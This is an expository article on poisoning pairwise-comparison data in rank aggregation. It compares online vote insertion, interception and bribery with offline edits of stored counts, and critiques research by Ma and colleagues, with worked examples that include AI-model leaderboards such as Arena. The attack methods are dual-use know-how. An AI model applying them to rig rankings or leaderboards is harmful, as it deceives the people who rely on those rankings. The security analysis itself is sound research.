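# Online poisoning of pairwise comparison data, compared with attacks on a finished ranking

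## How a stream of comparisons becomes a ranking

Rank aggregation turns many small judgments into one ordered list. In the simplest case, each judgment is a pairwise comparison, a record that a judge preferred item i to item j or that i beat j in a contest. An algorithm called the rank aggregator uses these comparisons to compute a score for every item, then sorts the items by score. Chess ratings, online polls and leaderboards of AI models all work this way. Part of the appeal of pairwise comparisons is that they are easy to make. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) note in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that most people find it harder to rate twenty films than to compare them two at a time.

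People have a reason to manipulate rankings that decide who gets elected or what gets bought or funded. An attacker can add false comparisons during collection (an online attack) or tamper with the stored comparisons between collection and aggregation (an offline attack). In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that online attacks are more practical. Collection takes a long time and often happens in the open with little supervision, whereas an attacker cannot replay a finished match or alter ballots in a sealed box. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what happens to a comparison after the judge makes it and before the ranking is published.

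### From a judgment to a table of counts

Pairwise comparisons can come from race results, crowdsourced labels or ballots. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) ranked the 87 drivers of the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 36 races with 43 cars in each. Each finishing order yields 903 pairwise comparisons. Ma and colleagues used 8,017 crowdsourced judgments in which 94 annotators said which of two photographed people was older. They also converted 64,081 ranked ballots from the 2002 election in County Meath, Ireland, into 652,817 comparisons, or about ten per ballot. A single voter, honest or not, can therefore add many comparisons at once.

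Votes between two AI answers are a newer kind of stream. On Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, a visitor types a question, two models with hidden names answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Each choice is one comparison, and it reaches the site mixed in with everyone else's votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking.

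Theorists usually model this step as a sampler, a random procedure that keeps some arriving comparisons and discards the rest. Arena's rule applies at the same point in the process but is fixed rather than random. Arena does use chance earlier, when it chooses which two models to show a visitor. Under its published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena can give new and leading models extra battles, and it then reweights the votes so that the uneven draw does not bias the scores. Such corrections usually give more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs.

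Each comparison that is kept goes into the comparison graph, which has a dot for each item and an arrow for each ordered pair. A number wᵢⱼ on the arrow records how often i has beaten j. In practice the graph is a table of counts. With n items it has n(n − 1) entries, so the 652,817 comparisons from Meath, with 14 candidates, are reduced to 182 numbers.

The table doesn't record when a comparison arrived or who made it. A fabricated comparison adds one to a count, just as an honest one does, and afterwards the table can't be used to tell the two apart. "Honest" here means that the comparison doesn't come from the attacker. Honest judges are often wrong, and about a fifth of the age judgments that Ma and colleagues collected contradict the people's true ages. Some systems keep the judges' identities next to the counts, which matters a lot for defence, but the standard aggregators don't use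 them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from counts to scores, most aggregators start from an assumption about how comparisons come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which often appears under the initials BTL because of a later contribution by Luce. Each item i has a positive score sᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

An item with score 3 beats an item with score 1 three times in four. Only ratios matter, so doubling every score changes no prediction, and the scores are typically scaled to sum to one. The model also assumes that comparisons are independent given the scores. Real streams do not fully satisfy this assumption, because ten comparisons from one ballot are hardly independent, and a coordinated attacker violates it.

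### Three aggregators on the same thirty comparisons

Suppose judges compare three items, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 6 to 4, B beats C 7 to 3, and A beats C 8 to 2.

**Maximum likelihood** looks for the scores under which the observed results would have been most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, it maximises the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

wᵢⱼ · log( sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ) ).

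This is logistic regression on pairs. In the example, the fitted scores are 0.52 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.14 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 6.1 times in ten, B beats C 7.1 times and A beats C 7.9 times, very close to the observed 6, 7 and 8. At the maximum of the likelihood, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which makes the effect of an extra win fairly easy to trace.

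**HodgeRank**, the method of Jiang and colleagues, works with differences between scores. It first turns each pair's record into a margin, the share of wins minus the share of losses. Six to four becomes 0.2, seven to three becomes 0.4, and eight to two becomes 0.6. It then picks scores whose differences come as close as possible to these margins in the least-squares sense, minimising the sum over pairs of

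(number of comparisons of i and j) · (sᵢ − sⱼ − margin of i over j)².

When judges have compared every pair equally often, the solution needs no computer. An item's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of items:

- A: (0.2 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.27
- B: (−0.2 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.07
- C: (−0.6 − 0.4) / 3 ≈ −0.33

The gaps between these scores match the margins exactly because 0.2 and 0.4 add up to 0.6. In most data, the margins don't add up this way. If C had beaten A by 6 to 4, the results would form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The scores would then be 0.07 for B, 0 for A and −0.07 for C, so B would rank first even though it lost to A. Each gap would miss its margin by about 0.27.

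Jiang and colleagues use the size of this leftover error as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They stress that circular preferences are common among people and need not come from mistakes, so a large leftover error is weak evidence of tampering.

**Rank Centrality** scores each item by the fraction of time a random walker spends on it in the long run. The walker stands on one item and at each step may move to another. In the three-item example, the walker picks one of the other two items at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that item won against the current one. From C, the weakest item, the walker moves to A with probability 0.40, moves to B with probability 0.35 and stays put with probability 0.25. From A, the walker stays put with probability 0.70. Beating a strong item is worth more than beating a weak one because the walker is on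 the strong item more often and so has more chances to move from it to the winner.

| Item | Wins out of 20 | Maximum likelihood | Rank Centrality | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| B | 11 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| C | 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

The match between maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality extends beyond this example. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and comparisons are unlimited, the walker's long-run visit frequencies are exactly proportional to the true scores. With limited data, Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items and found that the two methods had comparable errors. These errors shrank with the square root of the number of comparisons per pair, so four times the data halves the error. Ranking items by their share of wins did worse. When each item had met only some of the others, that method's error stayed above zero however often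 the judges repeated the comparisons, presumably because a share of wins doesn't account for which opponents an item faced.

All of these methods need a connected comparison graph. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, the data contain no information about how the groups rank relative to each other. For randomly chosen pairs, Negahban and colleagues put the minimum at roughly n log n pairs for n items.

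Ma and colleagues chose HodgeRank and Rank Centrality as the targets of their attack. Both methods have well-studied guarantees of recovering the true ranking from data with random noise, but these guarantees don't cover comparisons chosen by an attacker.

### When the order of arrival matters

None of the three aggregators takes any account of when a comparison arrived. The Elo system, which chess federations have used for decades, does. Every player carries a rating R, and after each game the update is

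new Rᵢ = old Rᵢ + K · (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the current rating gap, and K sets the size of the step. Take two players who both start at 1,000, with K = 32 and the chess convention that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If A wins the first game and B the second, A finishes on about 998.5 and B on about 1,001.5. Swap the two games and the ratings swap as well. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same two games gives a tie either way.

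The two systems are nonetheless closely related. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that each Elo update is a single gradient ascent step on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, using one comparison. A full fit uses all the comparisons and continues until it maximizes the likelihood. With enough data and one item's score fixed, there is at most one maximum. Elo uses each comparison once, in order, so later results carry more weight, and a larger K increases the imbalance.

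Elo gives extra weight to recent games, which is sensible for a chess player who is improving but mostly adds noise for an AI model that does not change between votes. Arena started with Elo in May 2023, and its operators found the ratings so unstable that they began averaging them across 1,000 random shufflings of the votes. That December, when Arena had over 130,000 votes, LMSYS, the research group behind the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model in the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Bradley-Terry assumes that an AI model's strength stays fixed, so Arena began to list different versions of the same commercial model separately. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

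Elo is still used. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) ranks models by Elo from AI evaluators' judgments and adds a Bradley-Terry fit because Elo scores change with the order of the match-ups.

The choice between Elo and a Bradley-Terry fit affects an attacker's timing. A false comparison does the most damage to an Elo ranking just before the ranking comes out, but it has the same effect on the final Bradley-Terry scores whenever it arrives. An attacker facing a Bradley-Terry fit may still prefer to wait, but only because more of the honest data is visible later.

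### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Anyone who studies such attacks needs a number for how far a ranking has moved, and most use Kendall's tau. Take every pair of items and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If there are n items and no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exact reversals, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3. The related Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order.

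Tau weighs all pairs equally, so it is easy to misread in work on attacks. Researchers often report the tau between the final ranking and the target ranking, which is the order the attacker wants the aggregator to produce. If the attacker wants only to swap the top two of ten items, the honest ranking already agrees with the target on 44 of 45 pairs, so an attack that changes nothing still scores 0.96. A successful swap may be worth a great deal to the attacker, but it raises tau only from 0.96 to 1.

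### What poisoning means

Poisoning here means corrupting the comparisons that go into the aggregator, without changing its algorithm, code or settings. The aggregator still processes the data correctly, but the ranking is wrong because some of the data are false. Checking the software or recomputing the scores from the published counts would therefore not reveal the attack.

When two items are close, a few fabricated comparisons can reverse their order. Adding four in which B beats A to the thirty comparisons above changes A's record against B from 6–4 to 6–8 and leaves the honest judgments unchanged. Maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality then both give B 0.45 and A 0.40, and HodgeRank gives B 0.19 and A 0.14, so B ranks first under all three. With only three fabricated comparisons, Rank Centrality already puts B ahead, while the other two methods leave A and B tied.

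## What access each kind of attack needs

To poison a ranking, an attacker has to get false data past whoever collects it. Ma and colleagues argue that this is hardest after the comparisons have taken place. For example, an attacker who obtains a sports league's whole comparison graph on 17 October might correctly calculate that the target ranking requires different results for matches on 25 September and 2 October, but those matches have already been played.

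An offline attacker can also act only between collection and aggregation, and the aggregator's operator must accept the altered counts without question. An attacker has far more opportunities during collection, which the defences around the aggregator often don't cover. Ma and colleagues add that checking where a comparison came from takes much more effort than making one up, so their online attacker leaves past comparisons alone and submits new ones that look like everyone else's.

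This argument confuses an event with the record of it. Nobody can replay the match of 25 September, but the aggregator works from an entry in a table, and anyone with write access can change that entry. A football result is safe mainly because thousands of people saw the match and would notice a false entry, whereas an anonymous visitor's vote on a website has no such witnesses. Sports data is also hard for an online attacker to poison, because they can't easily add a fictitious match to the fixture list.

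### The online attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

The attacker's goal is to make a particular item win. If k is that item, the attack succeeds when the aggregator's scores satisfy

sᵢ ≤ sₖ for every other item i.

Because a tie for first place counts as a success, three fabricated wins for B over A would be enough in the earlier example with thirty comparisons.

At step T, the attacker knows some or all of the T honest comparisons that have arrived so far, but none that will arrive later. Knowledge is complete if the attacker has seen every comparison at every step. Otherwise it is incomplete, whether the attacker has missed one comparison or almost all of them. Ma and colleagues concede that complete knowledge may be unrealistic and design a separate method for attackers without it.

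As for capability, the attacker may insert any comparisons at each step, up to a maximum number, but can't delete or flip anything already collected. The text is clear about this, but the formula for the resulting data doesn't match it:

C′(T) = ( C′(T − 1), C(T) \ C_A(T), c′ ).

Here C′(T − 1) is the poisoned data from the previous step, C(T) \ C_A(T) is the set of honest comparisons that the attacker has not seen, and c′ is the batch of fabricated ones. Read literally, the formula drops every honest comparison that the attacker did see. With complete knowledge, no honest comparisons would be left at all. The formula would also add each unseen comparison again at every later step. This is presumably a slip, and a version that fits the text would append the newest honest comparison c_T whether or not the attacker saw it:

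C′(T) = ( C′(T − 1), c_T, c′ ).

The literal formula describes an attacker who can block other people's votes, which takes far more access than submitting one's own.

Ma and colleagues also call the offline attacker a special case of the online one. This is true of what the attackers know, since an online attacker who has seen everything by the end of collection knows exactly what an offline attacker knows. But the offline attacker can do more, because it can raise or lower any count in the table. An online attacker who waits until the last minute sees nearly the same data but can still only add to it. Running an offline method at every step would not help, since its solution may require lowering a count.

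### Four routes

Besides altering stored comparisons or inserting new ones, an attacker can change a comparison on its way from the judge to the store, or get a real judge to make a false one.

| Route | What the attacker must read | What the attacker must write | When | Under whose identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the store | The stored comparisons or counts, at least in part | Changes to existing records | After collection ends and before aggregation | The honest judges' |
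| Intercepting a comparison in transit | Each relevant comparison as it passes | A reversed result, before the system records it | At the moment of each comparison | The honest judge's |
| Paying or persuading real judges | What the judges would otherwise have answered | Nothing, because the judges enter the false comparisons | Before or while they judge | The judges' own |
| Inserting comparisons | Nothing, though a view of the stream saves effort | New comparisons | At any time during collection | The attacker's own or an invented one |

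### Changing a comparison in transit

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dueling Bandit*, study interception. A dueling bandit is a learning system that repeatedly chooses two items, observes which one wins, and gradually settles on the best. The one they attack is called Relative Upper Confidence Bound, or RUCB. If it has compared items i and j N times by round t, it computes an optimistic estimate of how often i beats j:

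uᵢⱼ = (wins of i over j) / N + √(α ln t / N),

where α controls how much the system explores. An item stays in contention as long as its optimistic estimate is at least one half against every rival. In each round, RUCB normally picks an item still in contention and compares it with the rival that has the highest optimistic estimate against it.

The attacker sees which pair RUCB chose and which item won, and can reverse the result before RUCB records it. If the pair includes the target item k, the attacker tosses a coin weighted in k's favor and reverses the result if it doesn't match the coin. Other rounds need no interference. The attacker doesn't need to know the true preferences.

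With K items and T rounds, the number of flips grows only in proportion to K ln T, yet RUCB selects the target k in all but roughly K² ln T rounds. Few flips are needed because RUCB drops a rival once its record against k is clearly below one half, and the attacker then has nothing more to flip for that pair. For example, with ten items, 500,000 rounds, α = 0.6 and a coin that gives k 95 wins in 100, the threshold in the proof is about 93 comparisons with each of the nine rivals if the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure per rival, so fewer than 850 flips are enough.

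So few flips probably wouldn't be enough against a Bradley-Terry fit when the aggregator doesn't choose the comparisons. RUCB does choose them, so a rival that seems to be losing gets few further comparisons that could offset the flipped ones. In an ordinary stream, honest comparisons keep arriving for every pair, and the number of flips has to grow roughly in proportion to them. Arena is somewhere in between, since it chooses which models meet and can give the leading ones extra battles.

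Lyu and colleagues note that earlier work on dueling bandits usually gave the attacker all the outcomes in advance. Their attacker sees one result at a time, which is a real restriction, but still needs control of the channel between judge and system. They argue that this model is realistic, citing click fraud and fake comparisons on ranking sites. But these are examples of insertion, and a click fraudster usually can't reverse someone else's clicks.

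*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) argues that most earlier attacks on bandits assume unrealistic access. In those attacks, the attacker sees the system's choice and the feedback in every round and can rewrite the feedback before the system receives it. The paper argues that real attackers can at most register fake accounts and post fabricated reviews. It adds that the older models also underrate attackers in one way, because a fake account can supply feedback on any item, not just the one the system has chosen. Ma and colleagues make a similar case for insertion in a different kind of system. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) adopts the same fake-data model. It also points out that research on robust bandits, by contrast, typically assumes a weaker attacker who can't see the system's choice before corrupting the feedback.

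The defence that Lyu and colleagues propose does allow for an attacker who sees the choice. It adds a margin to each optimistic estimate,

α · A · √(ln t) / (N · K²),

where A is an upper limit on the number of flips the attacker can make. The margin keeps apparent losers in contention for longer, so a few false results can't eliminate a good item. With A = 0, the system is the original RUCB.

The defence requires the operator to know the attacker's limit, A, in advance, and Lyu and colleagues argue that no learner can cope with an attacker who has no limit. The guarantee also takes effect only after at least e^(K⁴/α²) rounds, a number with about 12,000 digits for the ten items and α = 0.6 used in their main experiments. The evidence that the defence works in practice therefore comes from simulations. With a limit of about 7,000 flips over 500,000 rounds, the number of choices wasted on inferior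 items grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Paying the judges

A bribed judge enters the false comparison, so the attacker needs no access to any computer. *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (Strada and Kułakowski, 2022) studies bribery in the analytic hierarchy process. In this decision method, an expert compares every pair of options and rates the strength of each preference on a scale from 1/9 to 9. In the paper's model, a briber pays one unit for each judgment the expert changes, however large the change, and wants to change as few as possible.

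The false judgments must also be consistent with one another, because users of this method commonly reject a set of judgments whose inconsistency, a measure of how far they contradict one another, exceeds 0.1. In one worked example with four options and six judgments, the honest judgments ranked the second option first, with a weight of 0.42, and the third option last, with 0.06. Changing the three judgments that involved the third option moved it to first place, with 0.39. Inconsistency fell from 0.142 to 0.045, so a reviewer applying the 0.1 limit would have rejected the honest judgments and accepted the bribed ones. In simulations, the better of two algorithms for choosing the changes nearly always succeeded when the initial inconsistency was no higher than about 0.15.

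The briber must know the honest judgments in advance, have a way to communicate with the expert, and have time to compute the changes. Strada and Kułakowski therefore recommend keeping third parties away from the experts and giving the experts neither too much nor too little time. Verifying identities would not help, because the bribed expert is a genuine member of the panel. In the example, a single expert supplies all the data, which favors the briber. Bribing one of the 94 annotators in Ma and colleagues' age data would achieve much less.

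### Results from voting theory

Voting theorists have studied similar attacks. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) gives a get-out-the-vote drive as an everyday example of "control by adding voters", in which the organizer decides who joins the electorate but the new voters keep their own preferences. In "bribery", the attacker picks existing voters and replaces their votes. Flipping a comparison is a small-scale form of bribery. Insertion resembles control by adding voters, except that the attacker also decides how the new voters vote.

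The same paper covers Copeland voting, in which a candidate earns points by winning head-to-head majority contests. If the briber buys whole ballots, deciding whether bribery can succeed is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But the problem can become easy if the briber pays separately for each changed pairwise preference and voters may have circular preferences. A comparison stream is more like this easier case, because comparisons can arrive one by one and need not form a consistent order.

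Those results assume that all the votes are known. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012), in *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*, drop this assumption. In their model, people vote one after another, and a coalition of manipulators can see past votes but not future ones. They study whether the manipulator whose turn it is can cast a vote that guarantees the coalition an acceptable winner, whatever the honest voters do afterwards.

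For some voting rules, deciding whether manipulators can guarantee their candidate's success is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than any problem in NP, even though computing the winner is easy. For plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the most votes win, it takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the manipulators' candidate has 40 votes and the strongest rival has 45, with ten manipulators and five honest voters still to come. The manipulators can bring their candidate to 50, and the honest voters can bring the rival to at most 50, so the manipulators can guarantee at least a tie. With six honest voters to come, the rival could reach 51 and win.

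If votes have different weights and the coalition wants its candidate to be the sole winner, the problem becomes computationally hard even under plurality. The honest voters can then block the plan by producing an exact tie, and checking whether they can do so may amount to splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For rules in which each voter approves or vetoes a fixed number of candidates, the problem is easy when all votes count equally.

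Hemaspaandra and colleagues also consider manipulators who don't know the order in which the remaining people will vote. The worst order for the manipulators is the one in which they all vote first. If they can guarantee success in that order, they can guarantee it in any order. This supports the intuition that an attacker gains, or at least loses nothing, by waiting to see more honest votes, as long as collection doesn't close unexpectedly.

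Two companion papers cover the cases closest to insertion and interception. *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) studies an organizer who must decide on the spot whether to add or remove each voter. One example is a candidate who goes door to door and can persuade only a limited number of unregistered people to vote. Again the problem is PSPACE-complete for some voting rules, even with two candidates, and easy for plurality.

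In *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2019), a briber has one chance to change each vote as it arrives. Someone who intercepts comparisons is in nearly the same position, but the briber also knows who will vote and in what order. For plurality and approval voting, the briber's problem is computationally easy unless voters differ in both price and vote weight.

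These results offer little protection for a ranking. The strongest hardness results concern specially built voting rules, such as one that uses a logical formula encoded in a candidate's name. They also concern guaranteed success against the worst possible future, whereas a real attacker may accept a good chance of success. Pairwise comparisons usually count equally, which removes one of the main reasons that manipulation is hard under natural voting rules. But these theorems don't cover HodgeRank, Rank Centrality or maximum likelihood, so they don't prove that attacks on those methods are easy either.

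### How far the immutability argument reaches

The strongest objection to Ma and colleagues is that their online attacker can insert votes but can't remove honest ones, while an insider can remove them during collection. In their paper on voter control, Hemaspaandra and colleagues imagine a dean who collects handwritten ballots at a faculty meeting and pockets a few before passing the rest to an assistant for counting. They note that a doctored voting machine could do the same, as long as it suppressed few enough ballots to escape detection.

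An administrator with write access to a vote database, or an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password, has even more power. They can wait until collection ends, see all the data, and change whichever records matter most. For them, an offline attack may well be more practical. The obstacle is a second copy of the data that they can't reach, such as paper ballots, a public list of results or a log held by someone else. Without such a copy, records don't become safer with time.

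Closed panels are a different kind of exception, because a committee of five named experts doesn't accept a sixth set of judgments from a stranger. An outsider has to bribe a member, intercept the answers or alter the file. Elections are partly closed too. The County Meath ballots came from a public election, where an attacker would have had to impersonate voters or stuff the ballot box to add votes. Simulating extra comparisons in those data shows how the aggregator would respond, but not that anyone could have got the extra ballots into the count.

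Insertion is most practical where anyone can contribute and the operator knows little about the contributors, as on many polling and rating websites. An outsider needs only accounts that look real, and how hard these are to get depends on the site's defences. Altering the site's stored data would require a break-in. The claim that online attacks are more practical therefore seems right here, at least for outsiders.

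Even there, complete knowledge is a strong assumption. A site may publish its ranking every week without showing each vote as it arrives. An attacker who can watch every vote in real time probably has some access to the site's internal systems, and it is then unclear why they couldn't also change something. An attacker can sometimes follow the votes without being able to change anything, for instance where a site displays running totals for every pair, but many sites don't.

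An attacker without this view can still insert comparisons. In the thirty-comparison example, four false wins for B over A changed the leader, and an attacker could have seen from the published scores alone that B was A's closest rival. But without the counts, the attacker couldn't have known that four were enough and would probably have inserted more than necessary.

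## Altering collected comparisons, and what a flip is worth against an insertion

An attacker who can edit the stored data after collection ends works with a fixed table of counts and must choose which entries to change. Ma and colleagues trace research on such attacks to an offline attack they published in 2021, which only tries to make the ranking wrong. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that tries to put a chosen item first. Neither work reports the smallest number of edits needed to succeed, although the comparison with online attacks depends on that number.

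### Edits as changes to a table

The 2021 attacker may insert, delete or flip comparisons. Inserting a win for i over j raises the count wᵢⱼ by one, and deleting such a win lowers it by one. Flipping it lowers wᵢⱼ by one and raises wⱼᵢ by one. Any mixture of edits therefore amounts to replacing the original table with another one. To avoid notice, the attacker accepts two limits:

- The changes to all the counts, ignoring their signs, add up to at most b.
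- No single count changes by more than l.

A flip changes two counts, so it uses two units of b, as much as an insertion and a deletion together. In the thirty-comparison example, flipping one of A's six wins over B changes their record from 6–4 to 5–5 and uses two units.

The attack is on HodgeRank, in the form that chooses scores to minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ · (1 − sᵢ + sⱼ)².

This form treats every comparison as a margin of 1 for the winner, and it gives the same scores as a fit to the average margins. The squared term measures how poorly the scores fit a comparison. With the scores from the example (0.27 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.33 for C), the squared error is 0.16 for a win by A over C and 2.56 for a win by C over A.

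Finding the best table of whole numbers is an integer programming problem, which can take impractically long to solve. The attack instead works with each count's share of the total, limits the overall shift in shares with a single budget α, and rounds to whole numbers at the end. The experiments therefore report α rather than b or l.

### With and without the fitted scores

The "dynamic" attacker knows the comparisons, the algorithm and the fitted scores. Its attack is a two-level optimisation in which the aggregator fits scores to the original table at the lower level. At the upper level, the attacker picks the table that those scores fit worst, within a limit on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in the shares. With the scores fixed, the attacker does best by moving weight from comparisons with small errors to comparisons with large ones. In the example, it mostly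 adds wins for C over A and removes wins for A over C.

The two levels interact less than the name suggests, because the lower level uses only the original table, while the aggregator will fit new scores to the poisoned one. The attacker therefore maximises the error of the old scores, which nobody will publish. A table that fits the old scores badly often, but not necessarily, produces a different ranking.

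The "static" attacker has the comparisons and the algorithm but not the scores, and plans for a worst case. It looks for the scores that would do best if the data were as unfavourable as possible within a Wasserstein ball around the original. A Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another, and here the movement is the change in each count's share. With pᵢⱼ for the original shares and N = n(n − 1) for the number of counts, the group reduces this problem to minimising

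(1/2N) Σ pᵢⱼ (1 − sᵢ + sⱼ)² + √( (α/4N) Σ (1 − sᵢ + sⱼ)² ).

The left-hand term is HodgeRank's usual error. The square root term gives equal weight to every possible comparison in both directions, so it is smallest when all the scores are equal. As α grows, this term dominates and the scores move closer together. The attacker solves for these scores, calculates each comparison's squared error under them, and shifts shares towards the comparisons with large errors, subject to a penalty that grows with the square of each shift. Finally, the attacker multiplies the shares by the desired total and rounds the results.

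The two attackers differ little in what they know. Ma and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that anyone who has all the comparisons and knows the algorithm can run it and obtain the scores. The 2021 work nonetheless treats the dynamic attack as impractical because that attack needs the scores.

### How far the correlation fell

The group tested both attacks on simulated data, the age judgments, the Meath ballots and a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The survey yields 221,670 comparisons, and the aggregator received a fifth of them. The simulated comparisons contained no honest mistakes. The table gives Kendall's tau between the aggregated ranking and a reference ranking. The reference is the true order for the simulated and age data, the order by first-preference votes for Meath, and HodgeRank's ranking from the full survey for sushi.

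| Data | No attack | Static, α = 0.00001 | Static, α = 0.001 | Static, α = 0.01 | Dynamic, α = 0.000001 | Dynamic, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10 items | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.69 | −1.00 | −0.73 | 0.51 |
| Simulated, 100 items | 1.00 | −0.82 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.77 | 0.49 |
| Age, 30 photographs | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −0.55 | 0.68 |
| Meath, 14 candidates | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.38 | −0.47 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
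| Sushi, 10 kinds | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.96 | −1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

With enough budget, the static attack roughly reverses every one of these rankings. Random editing has far less effect. Randomly adding 5% of comparisons and deleting 5% left tau at 0.96 for ten simulated items and raised it from 0.69 to 0.74 on the age data.

A static budget of 0.001 is probably large. If α limits the mean squared change in share, as the formula implies, then with ten items it lets a typical count shift by about 0.032 of the total, while the average count is 0.011 of the total. In the simulation, whenever tau turned negative, the poisoned data held more comparisons against the true order than in favour of it. An attacker who can do that has replaced most of the evidence. The result confirms that HodgeRank follows its data, which is not very surprising, and gives little indication of how few edits would be enough.

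A larger budget than necessary can also weaken the attack. Once false comparisons dominate, extra budget no longer lowers tau steadily. For 100 items, tau rose from almost −1 at α = 0.0001 to −0.68 at 0.001. A small static budget of 0.00001 brought the age ranking closer to the truth. Many of the age judgments are wrong, so an attack that shifts weight away from the honest data can accidentally remove errors.

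The dynamic attack's results are harder to interpret. Its α limits a χ² divergence, so the same number means something different for the two attacks. A χ² budget of one in a million would let the shares change by only about 0.14% on average, which seems far too little to lower tau from 1.00 to −0.73 on ten error-free items. Tau also stayed at −0.73 while the budget rose a thousandfold. This suggests something other than the stated budget, perhaps the rounding, determined the size of the attack. At α = 0.01, the dynamic attack left the sushi ranking intact.

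### Aiming at a chosen ranking

Like the later online attack, the 2022 attack is meant to make a chosen item win. In the experiments, the target ranking moves that item to the top and leaves the others in their original order. The attacker can again insert, delete or flip comparisons, but this time without limit. Ma and colleagues admit that this is "a kind of favoritism" towards the attacker and leave attacks with a limit to future research.

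Their title calls the target a "fixed point". The attacker can be seen as a function that turns target scores into a table of counts, and the aggregator as a function that turns a table of counts into published scores. The target scores are a fixed point of the combined function if the published scores equal them. The term therefore means that the attack hits its target exactly. It doesn't mean that a ranking would drift towards the target over repeated rounds, or that later honest comparisons couldn't move the ranking away from it.

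Ma and colleagues also prove that every game of this general kind has a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. But this says nothing about whether a particular target is within reach. The useful result is a condition on the counts. Writing tᵢ for item i's target score, and leaving out a small term that makes the solution unique, HodgeRank returns the target scores if, for every item i,

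Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ) = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)(tᵢ − tⱼ).

For each item, wins minus losses must equal a sum over its opponents, where each term is the number of comparisons with that opponent times the target gap between the two items. Ten items give ten equations for ninety counts, so many tables usually satisfy them. Among those with no negative counts, the attacker chooses the table with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original.

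Suppose the attacker in the thirty-comparison example wants A and B to swap scores, so that B has 0.27 and A has 0.07. One table that satisfies the condition has B beating A 6 to 4, B beating C 8 to 2 and A beating C 7 to 3. B then has 14 wins and 6 losses, a difference of 8, which equals the right-hand side, 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8. Reaching this table takes four flips, but two flips between A and B would be enough to put B first, with a score of 0.20 against A's 0.13.

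The method can easily make more edits than it needs to, because it requires exact scores when first place would be enough. Minimising squared changes also favours many small edits over a few large ones, since ten changes of one add 10 to the objective while a single change of ten adds 100.

Ma and colleagues prove that if the attacker can change every count and the optimisation has a solution, their algorithm finds a table from which HodgeRank produces the target scores. The proof shows that the method is sound, but an attacker with unlimited write access could also replace the whole table.

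Under partial access, the attacker can neither read nor change some of the comparisons. Rewriting only the visible ones would work if the hidden ones happened to fit the target scores, but Ma and colleagues call that unrealistic. Their attacker therefore guesses hidden counts that, together with the visible ones, would explain the scores the aggregator produced from the honest data. It then edits the visible counts so that the whole table, guesses included, yields the target scores. If the attacker knows only the order of the items, it makes up scores from their positions.

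Rank Centrality needs a different method because its scores are the long-run visit frequencies of a random walk. The attacker starts from the target frequencies, constructs a walk that would produce them, and works back to a table of counts. Ma and colleagues try a "reversible" construction, in which the walk moves between any two items equally often in each direction, and an "irreversible" one without this requirement.

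On the Meath ballots, the attacks on HodgeRank and the reversible attacks on Rank Centrality put the target candidate first and reproduced the whole target order for all four targets. They did so even when the attacker had only partial access or knew only the order. The irreversible attacks always left the target candidate in third or fourth place. On the age data, the attacks on HodgeRank put the target first in 14 of 15 cases, the reversible attacks in 13, and the irreversible attacks in 5.

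Ma and colleagues take the failures as a sign that irreversible Rank Centrality might resist attack, but the attacker can choose the reversible construction, which works well against the same aggregator.

The rest of the age ranking matched the target order poorly even when the target came first. For HodgeRank, tau with the target order was between 0.01 and 0.34, although the theorem guarantees an exact match under full access. Rounding to whole numbers may explain this. It distorts the age data much more than the Meath data, because the age data average about nine comparisons per count and the Meath data nearly 3,600.

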